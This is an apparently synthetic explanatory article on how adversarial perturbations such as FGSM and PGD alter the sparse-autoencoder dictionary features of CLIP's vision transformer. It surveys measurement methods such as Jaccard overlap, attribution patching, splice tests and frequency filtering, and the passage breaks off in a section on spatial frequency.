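# How Adversarial Images Appear in the Dictionary Features of Vision and CLIP Models

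## Adversarial images, CLIP and sparse dictionaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it though a person would not. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label it a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

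Such images are easy to make, but *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism behind them as still poorly understood. A sparse autoencoder is one way to look inside the model. It is a second network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of separate units, many of which respond to something a person can name. If one unit responds to gibbons and another to fur, researchers can check which of them the faint pattern on the panda activates. Much of the work applying sparse autoencoders to images is on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

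### How an attack finds its perturbation

An attacked image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. A number ε limits the size of δ, which is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ (l-infinity) limit, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, caps the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 limit, √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε, caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

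The formal definition that Stevinson and colleagues use requires only that the image stay within the limit ε and that the model's answer change. For convenience, it uses a small ε in place of checking that a person would still name the picture correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and say that fuller notions of similarity remain to be worked out.

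An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases, the source class is the image's true class. The target class is the wrong class the attacker chose in a targeted attack, or the wrong class the model ends up giving in an untargeted one.

To find δ, the attacker uses the gradient. Let L be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y little probability. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the direction and the rate at which a nudge to that value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

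x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is close to linear around x, no other change within the ℓ∞ limit raises it more, because the small increases from each pixel add up. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker attack because its effects on the loss mostly cancel. For a targeted attack, the target label t replaces y and the plus becomes a minus, so the step lowers the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as a single step of gradient descent on that loss.

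A deep network is only roughly linear, and only nearby. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is again the correct label, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. If a step carries the image outside the limit, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted image. Under ℓ∞ this means clipping every pixel value to within ε of its original value. Under ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε, and the step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. In their main experiments, Stevinson and colleagues set α to ε/4, take 50 steps and repeat the procedure from five starting points. A pixel value can reach its limit after four steps in one direction, so most of the 50 steps are adjustments.

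Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from a dataset of handwritten digits and a dataset of tiny photographs. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, but the perturbations were far apart and nearly orthogonal to one another. A single image thus has many different adversarial perturbations that work about equally well. They may not all disturb the same internal features, so a list of changed features from one run per image may partly reflect the starting point.

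### How CLIP names an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image's embedding and its own text's embedding, and lowers the similarity between the image's embedding and those of the other texts in the batch.

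The dictionaries described below come from versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer as the image encoder, though other versions use a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The results are called patch tokens. The model places one extra token, the CLS token (short for "class"), before the patch tokens. It corresponds to no patch.

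All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base size. Each layer has an attention part, in which every token takes in information from every other token, and a small network (an MLP) that processes each token by itself. Both parts add their output to the token's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After each layer there are 197 vectors of 768 numbers, which are the activations that a sparse autoencoder decomposes. CLIP computes its image embedding by applying a final linear projection to the CLS token from the last layer.

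In this design, attention reaches across the whole image from the first layer, so a change in one corner can affect the CLS token almost immediately, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Each layer also adds to a running total, so whatever an attack does to an early layer stays in the sum unless something later cancels it.

CLIP can sort images into classes without any training on those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP then picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand object classes, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

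The text embeddings work as the weights of a linear classifier, and an attack on the image leaves them untouched. That makes the attacker's aim easy to write down. Let e be the image embedding and u the text embedding of a class, both scaled to length one. The class margin, the score for the target class minus the score for the source class, is then

margin = e · (u_target − u_source)

up to a constant factor. A correctly classified image has a negative margin, and a successful attack must make it positive. With a thousand classes even that may not be enough, since a third class can overtake both. All the attack can do is move e.

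Typographic attacks exploit another well-known weakness of CLIP. Writing the word "tiger" across a photograph of something else can make CLIP answer "tiger". These attacks fall outside this definition because the writing is plainly visible and isn't limited by a small ε. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covers them at length.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

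The 768 numbers in a token's activation are hard to interpret one at a time because a single number may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. For example, a flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles. If three features are represented by arrows of equal length drawn from one point, 120 degrees apart, activity along one arrow shifts what the model reads out along the other two. This is called interference, and it does little damage as long as few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units, and more features share directions when the features are rarer in the data.

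A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector z into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds z from that list. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained one called PatchSAE on CLIP, in a form that is typical:

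f = ReLU( W_enc (z − b) )

ẑ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. A dictionary feature is one unit of the autoencoder. It has an activation, which is its entry in f, and a direction in the model's activation space, which is its column of W_dec. The rebuilt vector ẑ is the offset plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and PatchSAE has 64 features for each of the 768 dimensions, or 49,152 in all.

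Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The number of features active on an input is its L0.

A TopK autoencoder enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of f and setting the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, a variant that *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) applies to CLIP, fixes only the average number of active features over a batch, so one input may use more features than another. An adversarial change can raise or lower the number of active features (L0) in a ReLU dictionary, but not in a plain TopK dictionary, where L0 is k on every input (or at most k, in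 versions that also discard negative entries). An attack that disturbs many features in a plain TopK dictionary will show up only as some features replacing others. Interpreting an unchanged L0 therefore requires knowing which kind of dictionary was used.

Either way the reconstruction is imperfect, and any part of an attack that falls in the leftover z − ẑ will not appear in any feature. The effect of imperfect reconstruction on accuracy varies considerably. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the CLS activations of one CLIP model with TopK reconstructions, and its accuracy on a small version of ImageNet fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the variant. On another dataset, one of the variants slightly improved accuracy. They conclude that the features most useful for rebuilding an activation may not be the most useful for classifying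 the image. If so, a dictionary's features may not explain a classification error.

### What dictionaries trained on CLIP contain

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that most sparse autoencoders for CLIP learn only from the image encoder's residual stream, so their features have no text labels. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and looking at what they share.

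Lim and colleagues used this method to find features of quite different kinds in PatchSAE, which they trained on the output of the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers. One feature is active on patches that show a dog's nose. Another responds to hens, and is active on the bird in two pictures of very different styles. Others respond to the colour yellow, to netting and to the printed word MILK. When the researchers removed selected features and had CLIP classify from what was left, its predictions changed, so at least some of these features carry information that CLIP uses to tell classes apart. They also found a large cluster of features that are rarely and weakly active, many of which they could not interpret.

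The largest public collection comes from Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained autoencoders for CLIP and for DINO, a vision transformer that learns from images alone. The autoencoders cover every layer, in ReLU and TopK versions, with separate dictionaries for the CLS token and for patches. Surprisingly many features are active. In one CLIP model, an ordinary patch has an L0 (number of active features) of about 500 or more, compared with between 12 and 74 per token in comparable dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small. Five hundred is about 1% of a dictionary of 49,152, but that many active features make the effect of an attack harder to spot. The number also changes with depth. The steering study found that the CLS token has few active features in the early layers and many from about the sixth or seventh onward. An attacked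 image should therefore be compared with its own clean version, at the same layer and the same token.

Some single features can strongly affect CLIP's answer. The steering study forced individual features to a very high activation and recorded how CLIP's answers changed. A "Dragon" feature sent most of the probability to the word "dragon". Of 12,000 features tested in layer 11, 1,322 passed the threshold for this kind of focused effect. The others either had little effect or influenced many concepts, sometimes thousands. Forcing a feature this hard is very different from making a faint change to the pixels, so the result shows only that CLIP has internal directions that would decide its answer if an attack could push them far enough.

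### Three candidate answers

There are three plausible accounts of what dictionaries for every layer of the model would show when the model misclassifies the altered panda image as a gibbon.

The simplest possibility is that the attack switches on features of the target class. A few gibbon features would rise sharply, panda features would fall, and the rest of the dictionary would mostly stay the same. The changes should be easy to name and appear mainly in the late layers, especially in the CLS token. But CLIP computes the image embedding directly from the final CLS token, so any successful attack must have moved that token in favour of the target class. Gibbon features in the last layer are therefore almost guaranteed, whatever produced them. They become informative if they appear earlier, or if removing them restores the correct answer.

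Another account is that the attack works through many incidental features, meaning dictionary features that it changes even though their usual meaning concerns neither the source nor the target class. A netting feature rises slightly, a yellow feature falls slightly, and so do hundreds or thousands of others, each overlapping slightly with the direction from panda to gibbon. We would expect this from superposition, and in simple models we can calculate exactly how the overlaps add up. The changes should be numerous, small and without a common theme, and they could occur at any layer where features share directions. This account is also the hardest to test by counting. A threshold for "active" can hide small changes, and a TopK encoder removes the weakest features entirely. Calling a feature incidental also requires knowing its usual meaning, which is unknown for a good part of the PatchSAE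 dictionary.

The attack may instead act on texture. An adversarial perturbation is itself a fine-grained pattern, and it might activate features for fur, grain, stripes or fine edges that the model has learned to associate with gibbons. The changed features would then share a recognisable theme, but it would be a type of surface rather than an object. They should appear first in the early layers and in the patch tokens, which are still close to the pixels. Their number is harder to predict, since a pattern that covers the whole picture could disturb a modest set of texture features on nearly every patch. Random noise is also a fine-grained pattern, yet it rarely fools the model, so this explanation only works if an attack affects texture features differently from noise of equal strength. It is also relevant to the dispute over non-robust features, which is about whether such patterns are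 real but fragile evidence of the class.

All three accounts can be true of the same image at different layers. The perturbation could change texture features in the first layers, spread over many loosely related features in the middle ones, and activate a "gibbon" feature at the CLS token, while the residual stream still carries the earlier changes. Researchers who examine only one layer would then find one of the three and might mistake it for the whole explanation. The categories are also less separate than their names suggest. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labeled "dog" may draw on evidence from the whole animal or may respond mainly to a local texture such as fur, and the images that activate it most strongly will contain dogs in either case. Similarly, a "gibbon" feature that activates on an attacked panda could be a target-class feature or a texture feature with a misleading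 name.

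## How an adversarial change is read through a dictionary

To see what an attack changes inside CLIP, researchers run the original and attacked images through the model, encode the activations from the same place with the same sparse autoencoder, and compare the two lists of features. This is easy to do, but it is harder to know how large a difference any faint change to the image would cause, and how much of the difference affects the model's answer.

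### Three versions of each image

The attack should target the model alone, with the autoencoder applied only after the perturbation is finished. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) instead targeted the autoencoders of language models, changing a single token of text to alter the features as much as possible. In one model, only about 20 to 30% of the most active features stayed the same. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' activations still recognised the topic or tone of the text, with the share of misses rising by at most 4.5 percentage points. The attack mostly exploited a weakness in the autoencoder, so a perturbation made that way would not help explain why CLIP mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

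Researchers keep each image that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, paired with its attacked version. Stevinson and colleagues collected 10,000 such pairs for a CLIP model, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 on the change to each image.

They also used a third version of the images, with random noise in place of the attack. Any faint pattern will disturb some features, and the noisy version shows how many. The relevant measure is how much further the attacked image departs from the original than the noisy one does. For a fair comparison, the noise has to be as large as the attack, and the ℓ∞ limit doesn't ensure this. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the Euclidean length of a perturbation with every value at +ε or −ε, and PGD pushes many pixel changes to that limit. Noise that moves every value by exactly ε, up or down at random, is a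 closer match.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* compares clean images with FGSM and PGD versions in ResNet18, a convolutional network, using 100,000 images per condition. It has no random-noise condition, so it can't show how much of a difference any fine pattern of the same strength would have made.

### Layers and tokens

Stevinson and colleagues examined CLIP layer by layer, using separate dictionaries for the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens.

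Averaging over patches is convenient because it gives one list of features per image, but it can hide local changes. The model cuts an image into 49 patches. If the attack would raise a feature by 2 in one patch and not change it in the others, averaging reduces the rise to about 0.04, and the feature may not activate at all. A rise in one patch can also cancel a fall in another.

The alternative is to encode every patch separately and summarise afterwards. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains its dictionaries on single patches sampled at random. For the summary, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which looks for attacked images inside a model that answers questions about pictures, proposes a score for each feature j:

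scoreⱼ = (highest activation in any patch) × log(1 + number of patches where the feature is active)

Either a strong change in one spot or a weak change across the whole image can raise this score. The logarithm keeps widespread features from crowding out local ones.

### Comparing the features

Let A be the set of features active on the original image and B the set active on the attacked one. A feature is active if its activation exceeds a threshold τ, and L0 is the number of active features. Stevinson and colleagues repeated their counts with τ = 0.1, which keeps only the stronger features, and with τ = 0.001, which keeps nearly all of them.

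The overlap is the number of features in both sets. Since it tends to grow with L0, it is hard to compare across layers. Jaccard similarity corrects for this by dividing the overlap by the number of features in either set:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the original and attacked images each have 500 active features and share 400, their Jaccard similarity is 400/600, or 0.67. If the attacked image still has all 500 original features but adds 500 new ones, the similarity falls to 0.5. A low Jaccard similarity can therefore mean that features were replaced or only that new ones were added, and L0 is needed to distinguish the two cases.

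These numbers also need the noise comparison, because a dictionary's active features can shift a lot in response to changes that hardly matter. Li and colleagues found that replacing one word with a synonym, with no attack involved, changed about 30% of a text's most active features.

Set measures ignore how strongly a feature responds. To capture strength, one can compute the change in each feature, Δfⱼ = fⱼ(attacked) − fⱼ(original), and average that change over images. This is safer than averaging the activations of all active features in each image and comparing the averages, because an attack that switches on many weak features lowers the average even when every original feature is as strong as before.

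It also helps to know whether a change recurs. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) varied the wording and format around a prompt and selected features that changed strongly and in the same direction under most variants. On new variants, those features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. The paper studies language models, but the same test would suit PGD well because attacks from different starting points produce very different perturbations. A feature that rises in nine runs out of ten is more likely to be part of how the attack works than one that rises in a single run.

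Finally, researchers need to know what a changed feature normally responds to. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) introduced a class selectivity index for single units of a network:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains, a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0 and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The averages must come from ordinary images, because if they included attacked ones, any feature the attack activated might look like a feature of the target class.

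To sort features by their role in an attack, one can compute the index with the target class in place of the strongest class, and then again with the source class. A feature that scores low on both may be incidental, but not necessarily. According to the 2018 paper, a unit with a little information about every class also gets a low score. A fur feature would be like this, and it might still help to separate gibbons from pandas. The index can also mislead in the other direction, because a feature that is active on only one test image scores exactly 1. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) averages each unit's response over the whole image before computing the index, so a strong response to a small detail counts for little.

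### From changed features to the class margin

None of these measures shows which changes push the model towards the wrong answer. For that, the change in the activation has to be split into parts. Write dⱼ for the direction of feature j, and r for the reconstruction error z − ẑ. Then

z = b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ + r

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a language model and treats the error as a separate component of the model. The error accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance in the paper's dictionaries, which is too much to ignore.

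Subtracting the original image's activation from the attacked image's removes the constant b:

Δz = Σ Δfⱼ dⱼ + Δr

The equation is exact only because r is defined as whatever is left over. It would also hold for a dictionary of random directions, so it provides no evidence that the features mean anything.

Now suppose the class margin is a linear function of the activation, g · z plus a constant. In a classifier with a linear last layer, g is the target class's weight vector minus the source class's. The change in the margin is then

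Δmargin = Σ (g · dⱼ) Δfⱼ + g · Δr

The feature's margin weight, g · dⱼ, is how much the margin rises when the feature rises by 1. The feature's contribution is this weight times the feature's change, and its share is that contribution divided by the total.

Mei and Ma applied the same product to linear classifiers that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. Features with strong, consistent changes contributed about twice as much, on average, as those with the largest weights. So a list of the features that matter most for "gibbon" in general does not identify the features behind a particular error, since some of them may hardly have changed.

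In an invented example, an attack lowers one source feature by 1.2, raises one target feature by 0.5, and raises each of 40 incidental features by 0.1. The reconstruction error changes too.

| Part of the change | Change in activation | Margin weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source feature | −1.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Target feature | +0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 40 incidental features | +0.1 each | 0.3 each | 1.2 | 30% |
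| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.6 | 15% |
| Total | | | 4.0 | 100% |

Suppose the source feature falls from 2.0 to 0.8 during the attack, one unrelated feature stays active throughout, and the target and incidental features all start at zero. L0 then rises from 2 to 43, and the Jaccard similarity is 2/43, or about 0.05. Incidental features make up 40 of the 41 newly active features but account for only 30% of the change in the margin, so these counts exaggerate their role. The source feature also accounts for 30%, but its change doesn't affect either measure because it stays active.

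The threshold matters just as much. The incidental features have activations of exactly 0.1, so if "active" means above 0.1, L0 rises only from 2 to 3 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The same attack now appears to target the class precisely. Both descriptions are correct for their thresholds, but neither is close to the 30/25/30/15 split.

Real attacks also move features that push back towards the source class. Their contributions are negative, so the positive shares can add up to well over 100%. A share also doesn't determine whether the attack would have failed without that part, because this depends on the starting margin too. In the example, the 40 incidental features contribute 1.2 of the 4.0 increase in the margin, a share of 30%. If the margin started at −3.0, the attack brings it to +1.0, and removing their contribution would leave −0.2, so the model would return to the source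 class. If it started at −2.0, the attack brings it to +2.0, and the same removal would leave +0.8, so the model would still be wrong.

### When the readout is not linear

The sum is exact only if the margin depends linearly on the activation. In CLIP this fails even at the last layer, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the image embedding. That length depends on all the features, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. Vision transformers also normalise the CLS token just before the projection, which adds another division. If researchers hold both divisors at their values for the original image, the sum becomes exact again, but for a readout slightly different from CLIP's.

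In earlier layers the problem is bigger, because several rounds of attention and MLPs lie between the activation and the answer. The usual approach is to replace g with the gradient of the margin at the original image's activation:

Δmargin ≈ Σ (∇margin · dⱼ) Δfⱼ + ∇margin · Δr

The sum must now also run over all tokens. In the third layer, for example, much of the information that will determine the answer is still in the patch tokens, and attention moves it to the CLS token later. A dictionary for the CLS token alone would miss this information.

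The general method is called attribution patching. Marks and colleagues checked it on a small language model and found that it estimated feature effects accurately except in the earliest layers, where its estimates were too low. Their inputs were ordinary text such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Adversarial images may be harder. PGD has to keep recomputing the gradient as it changes the image, so the gradient at the original image may describe the finished attack poorly.

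*SAGE* (2024) notes that an activation need not be linearly related to the final measure, and recommends integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the original activation and the changed one. Marks and colleagues used ten points. With enough points along a straight line, the contributions add up to the true change in the margin, although the intermediate activations may not correspond to any real image.

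The same total change can be divided among features in more than one way. Suppose the margin rises by the product of two features, and the attack moves both from 0 to 1. The gradient at the starting point is zero for both, so the simple approximation assigns both features zero. Integrated gradients assign half of the increase to each, yet undoing either change alone would remove the whole increase. As Mei and Ma note, nonlinear computations can require extra terms for features that act together, and a list with one number per feature can't include those terms.

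### Where the reading breaks down

An adversarial image is unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data. Joseph and colleagues trained their general-purpose dictionaries on ImageNet photographs, and a feature's name is based only on the images that activate it most strongly. An attack may activate the same feature weakly, and alongside features that never occur with it in a photograph. An activation of 0.1 for the "netting" feature on an attacked panda image is therefore poor evidence that CLIP detects anything like netting there.

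*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tested whether the size of the reconstruction error can reveal an attack, since an autoencoder might do badly on inputs it wasn't trained for. It found negligible differences in error between clean and attacked images. A normal error therefore does not show that an input is ordinary, or that its features have their ordinary meaning.

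The encoder may also turn a small shift in the activation into a large change in the features. TopK dictionaries are especially prone to this, because a feature just below the cutoff is set to zero, and a tiny push can make it jump to the cutoff value. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in language models ("margin" here means a feature's distance from the cutoff and is unrelated to classes). Removing a single feature in one layer changed which features the next layer's TopK dictionary selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a ReLU dictionary, where activations rise continuously from zero, the corresponding share was 5%.

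The choice of dictionary affects more than L0. On the same attacked image, a TopK dictionary could show some features replacing others where a ReLU dictionary shows many small changes in activation. The evidence is from language models, but the TopK cutoff works the same way in a dictionary for CLIP.

The split of Δz offers a partial check on this. If the features change more than the activation itself does, the error term must offset the excess. For example, if the margin rises by 1.0 while the features' contributions add up to 3.0, the error term must contribute −2.0. A large error term with the opposite sign suggests that much of the apparent change comes from the encoder. An error term near zero suggests that the features' total is about right, but individual features can still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

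### The splice test

A splice test checks whether the dictionary keeps the information that determines the model's output. The researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation z with the reconstruction ẑ, and runs the remaining layers on ẑ. Stevinson and colleagues did this for original, attacked and noisy images, one layer at a time, to check whether the model still classified the original images correctly and whether the attacks still succeeded. If the attacked images returned to their correct class, the autoencoder would have filtered out the attack, and its features could not explain the error. In their tests on CLIP, most attacks still succeeded.

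The test needs both the attacked and the original images. If an autoencoder produced only garbage, the model would misclassify almost every attacked image, as if the attack had survived, and only errors on the original images would show that the autoencoder was at fault. For the same reason, it is better to check that the model still gives the *same* wrong answer than to count all wrong answers.

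Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the answer flips. In the example above, the features contribute 3.4 of the 4.0. Suppose the error term is zero on the original image. If the margin started at −3.0, the spliced attack raises it to +0.4 and counts as a success. If the margin started at −3.6, the full attack raises it to +0.4, but the spliced attack raises it only to −0.2 and counts as filtered out. The features account for 85% of the effect in both cases. Reporting the margin would avoid this inconsistency.

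Joseph and colleagues report a finer score for ordinary images. They measure how much the loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and compare this with the rise when zeros replace it. A score of 100% means the reconstruction did not raise the loss. But the score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise it. For one dictionary, on the MLP output of CLIP's first layer, the reconstruction raised the loss from 3.41 to 3.50 and scored 90%. For another, one layer later, it raised the loss from 3.41 to 4.52 but scored 91%, because zeros there raised the loss to above 16.

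Where the splice is made also matters. If it replaces only the CLS token in an early layer, the attack can still affect the output through the unchanged patch tokens, so its success is very weak evidence about the dictionary.

When a dictionary passes at every relevant token, its reconstruction contains enough of the adversarial change to cause the model's mistake, so it is reasonable to look for the cause among the dictionary's features. Passing does not show which features are responsible or whether their names are right. It also does not show that the discarded reconstruction error was harmless, since that error may contain a redundant part of the attack that could have caused the mistake on its own.

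The reconstruction may exaggerate the attack. Li found that predicting more accurately which features enter and leave a TopK dictionary made predictions of the language model's output worse, because those features, when decoded back into the model, produced a larger change than the model had made. If the same happens with attacked images, part of the effect that remains after splicing in the reconstruction could come from the dictionary's abrupt switching of features. Comparing the spliced margin with the real one would reveal this, but counting the attacks that still succeed would not.

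## Texture features and the early layers

If an attack works by imitating textures such as fur or grain, signs of it should appear in the model's early layers. There is good evidence that attacks on CLIP depend on fine image detail. There is also some evidence, from another model, that early dictionary features respond to attacks, but the link between the two findings is mostly inferred.

### How a pixel change becomes a token change

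A perturbation enters a vision transformer through the patch embedding, the linear map that turns each patch into a token. Write p for the pixel values of one patch, δₚ for the attack's change to them, and E for the matrix of the map. Then

E(p + δₚ) = Ep + Eδₚ

The token changes by Eδₚ regardless of the image. CLIP then normalises each token, and from that step on the perturbation's effect also depends on the image.

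Each row of E is a filter, with one weight for every pixel value in the patch, and its output is large when the patch resembles the filter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of these filters look like building blocks for the fine structure inside a patch. When a faint pattern matches a filter, small contributions add up, as they do with the loss in FGSM. In the CLIP model that Stevinson and colleagues examined, a patch is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If all of a filter's weights have the same size, a perturbation that moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight changes the output about 55 times as much (the square root of 3,072) as one that moves each value up or down by ε at random. Real filters have unequal weights, which lowers the ratio, and PGD raises the loss rather than the output of any single filter. But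 the same principle explains how an invisible change to the image can be a strong signal after the model's first step.

The embedding also reduces each patch's 3,072 numbers to 768, so it discards at least three quarters of the independent patterns that a patch can hold. Random noise spreads equally over all patterns, so it loses about three quarters of its energy in this step. The gradient that PGD follows contains none of the discarded patterns, although taking its sign brings some of them back. In models with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a patch has only 768 numbers, so the embedding need not discard anything.

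The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image, so an attack can reach it only through the attention in the first layer. In one dictionary that Joseph and colleagues trained on the MLP output of that layer, about 2,860 features are active per image, summed over its 50 tokens, but only about three of those are on the CLS token. Researchers looking for early effects therefore have to examine the patch tokens.

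Features for edges, texture and fine detail are plausibly among the first to respond to an adversarial perturbation. An early feature is computed from little more than the filter outputs of its own patch and what one or two rounds of attention have brought in from other patches. It should therefore tend to represent simple patterns, and a perturbation is a simple pattern repeated with variations across the image. This argument from the architecture doesn't establish which features actually respond, though.

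### Removing the fine detail

The evidence about CLIP comes from the image side. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. A gradual fade from bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency, and the weave of a cloth has a high one. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest wave repeats 112 times, once every two pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves and weakens or removes the high-frequency ones, which blurs the image.

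Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, applied such filters to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, making the filter gradually stricter, and measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its filtered copy. They did this for the original images, for copies with Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve), and for copies attacked with either PGD or AutoAttack, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size.

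The embeddings of the original images changed slowly as the filter removed fine detail. The embeddings of noisy images followed almost the same curve, even with noise of up to 4/255. The embeddings of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed the middle and high frequencies, even when the attack was limited to 1/255. Nie and colleagues found the same separation on 15 further datasets, with 300 images from each.

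The similarity is between an image and its own filtered copy, so a sharp fall means that the filter removed something with a large effect on the embedding. An attack moves the embedding a long way, and blurring removes much of what moved it. Noise hardly moves the embedding, so there is little for the filter to undo. Yet noise is also rich in fine detail, and here its limit was four times as large as that of the weakest attack. CLIP must therefore be misled by how the attack arranges fine detail rather than by the amount of it.

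The filter does not remove the whole attack, either. Nie and colleagues also tested an existing defence that blurs every image before CLIP classifies it. On ImageNet, with PGD limited to 1/255, CLIP alone classified 63.9% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. With blurring, it classified 58.1% and 30.5% correctly, so it recovered about half of its original accuracy on clean images. Against a longer attack with a limit of 4/255, on pictures of pets, flowers, food and cars, blurring gave 68.2% accuracy on clean images and 11.3% on attacked ones. Some of the effect of a strong attack must survive in the frequencies the filter lets through.

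Their own defence does much better, but it is weaker evidence about frequency. It flags an image whose embedding changes too much under the filter, then adds a small correction to the pixels that pulls the embedding towards that of the filtered copy and pushes it away from where the attack left it. On the general object datasets, pulling alone gave 51.6% accuracy under attack, and pulling and pushing together gave 69.8%. The push helps because an untargeted attack moves the embedding away from the correct class, so reversing that movement leads back towards it. On one dataset of scenes, corrected images were classified more accurately (66.3%) than clean ones (63.0%), which is hard to explain unless the attack had revealed information about the correct label.

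### Why attacks on CLIP use fine detail

Nie and colleagues argue that CLIP is more sensitive to the middle and high frequencies, so an attack with a small limit gets more effect from them. They support this with two measurements. One is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each wave:

S(u, v) = average over images of ‖ ∂L / ∂|F(x)ᵤᵥ| ‖

Here F(x) is the Fourier transform of the image, and u and v are the frequencies in its two directions. S stays large well beyond the low frequencies. The middle and high frequencies contain about 90% of the gradient's energy in CLIP models of three sizes, and 95% in a fourth model that takes larger images.

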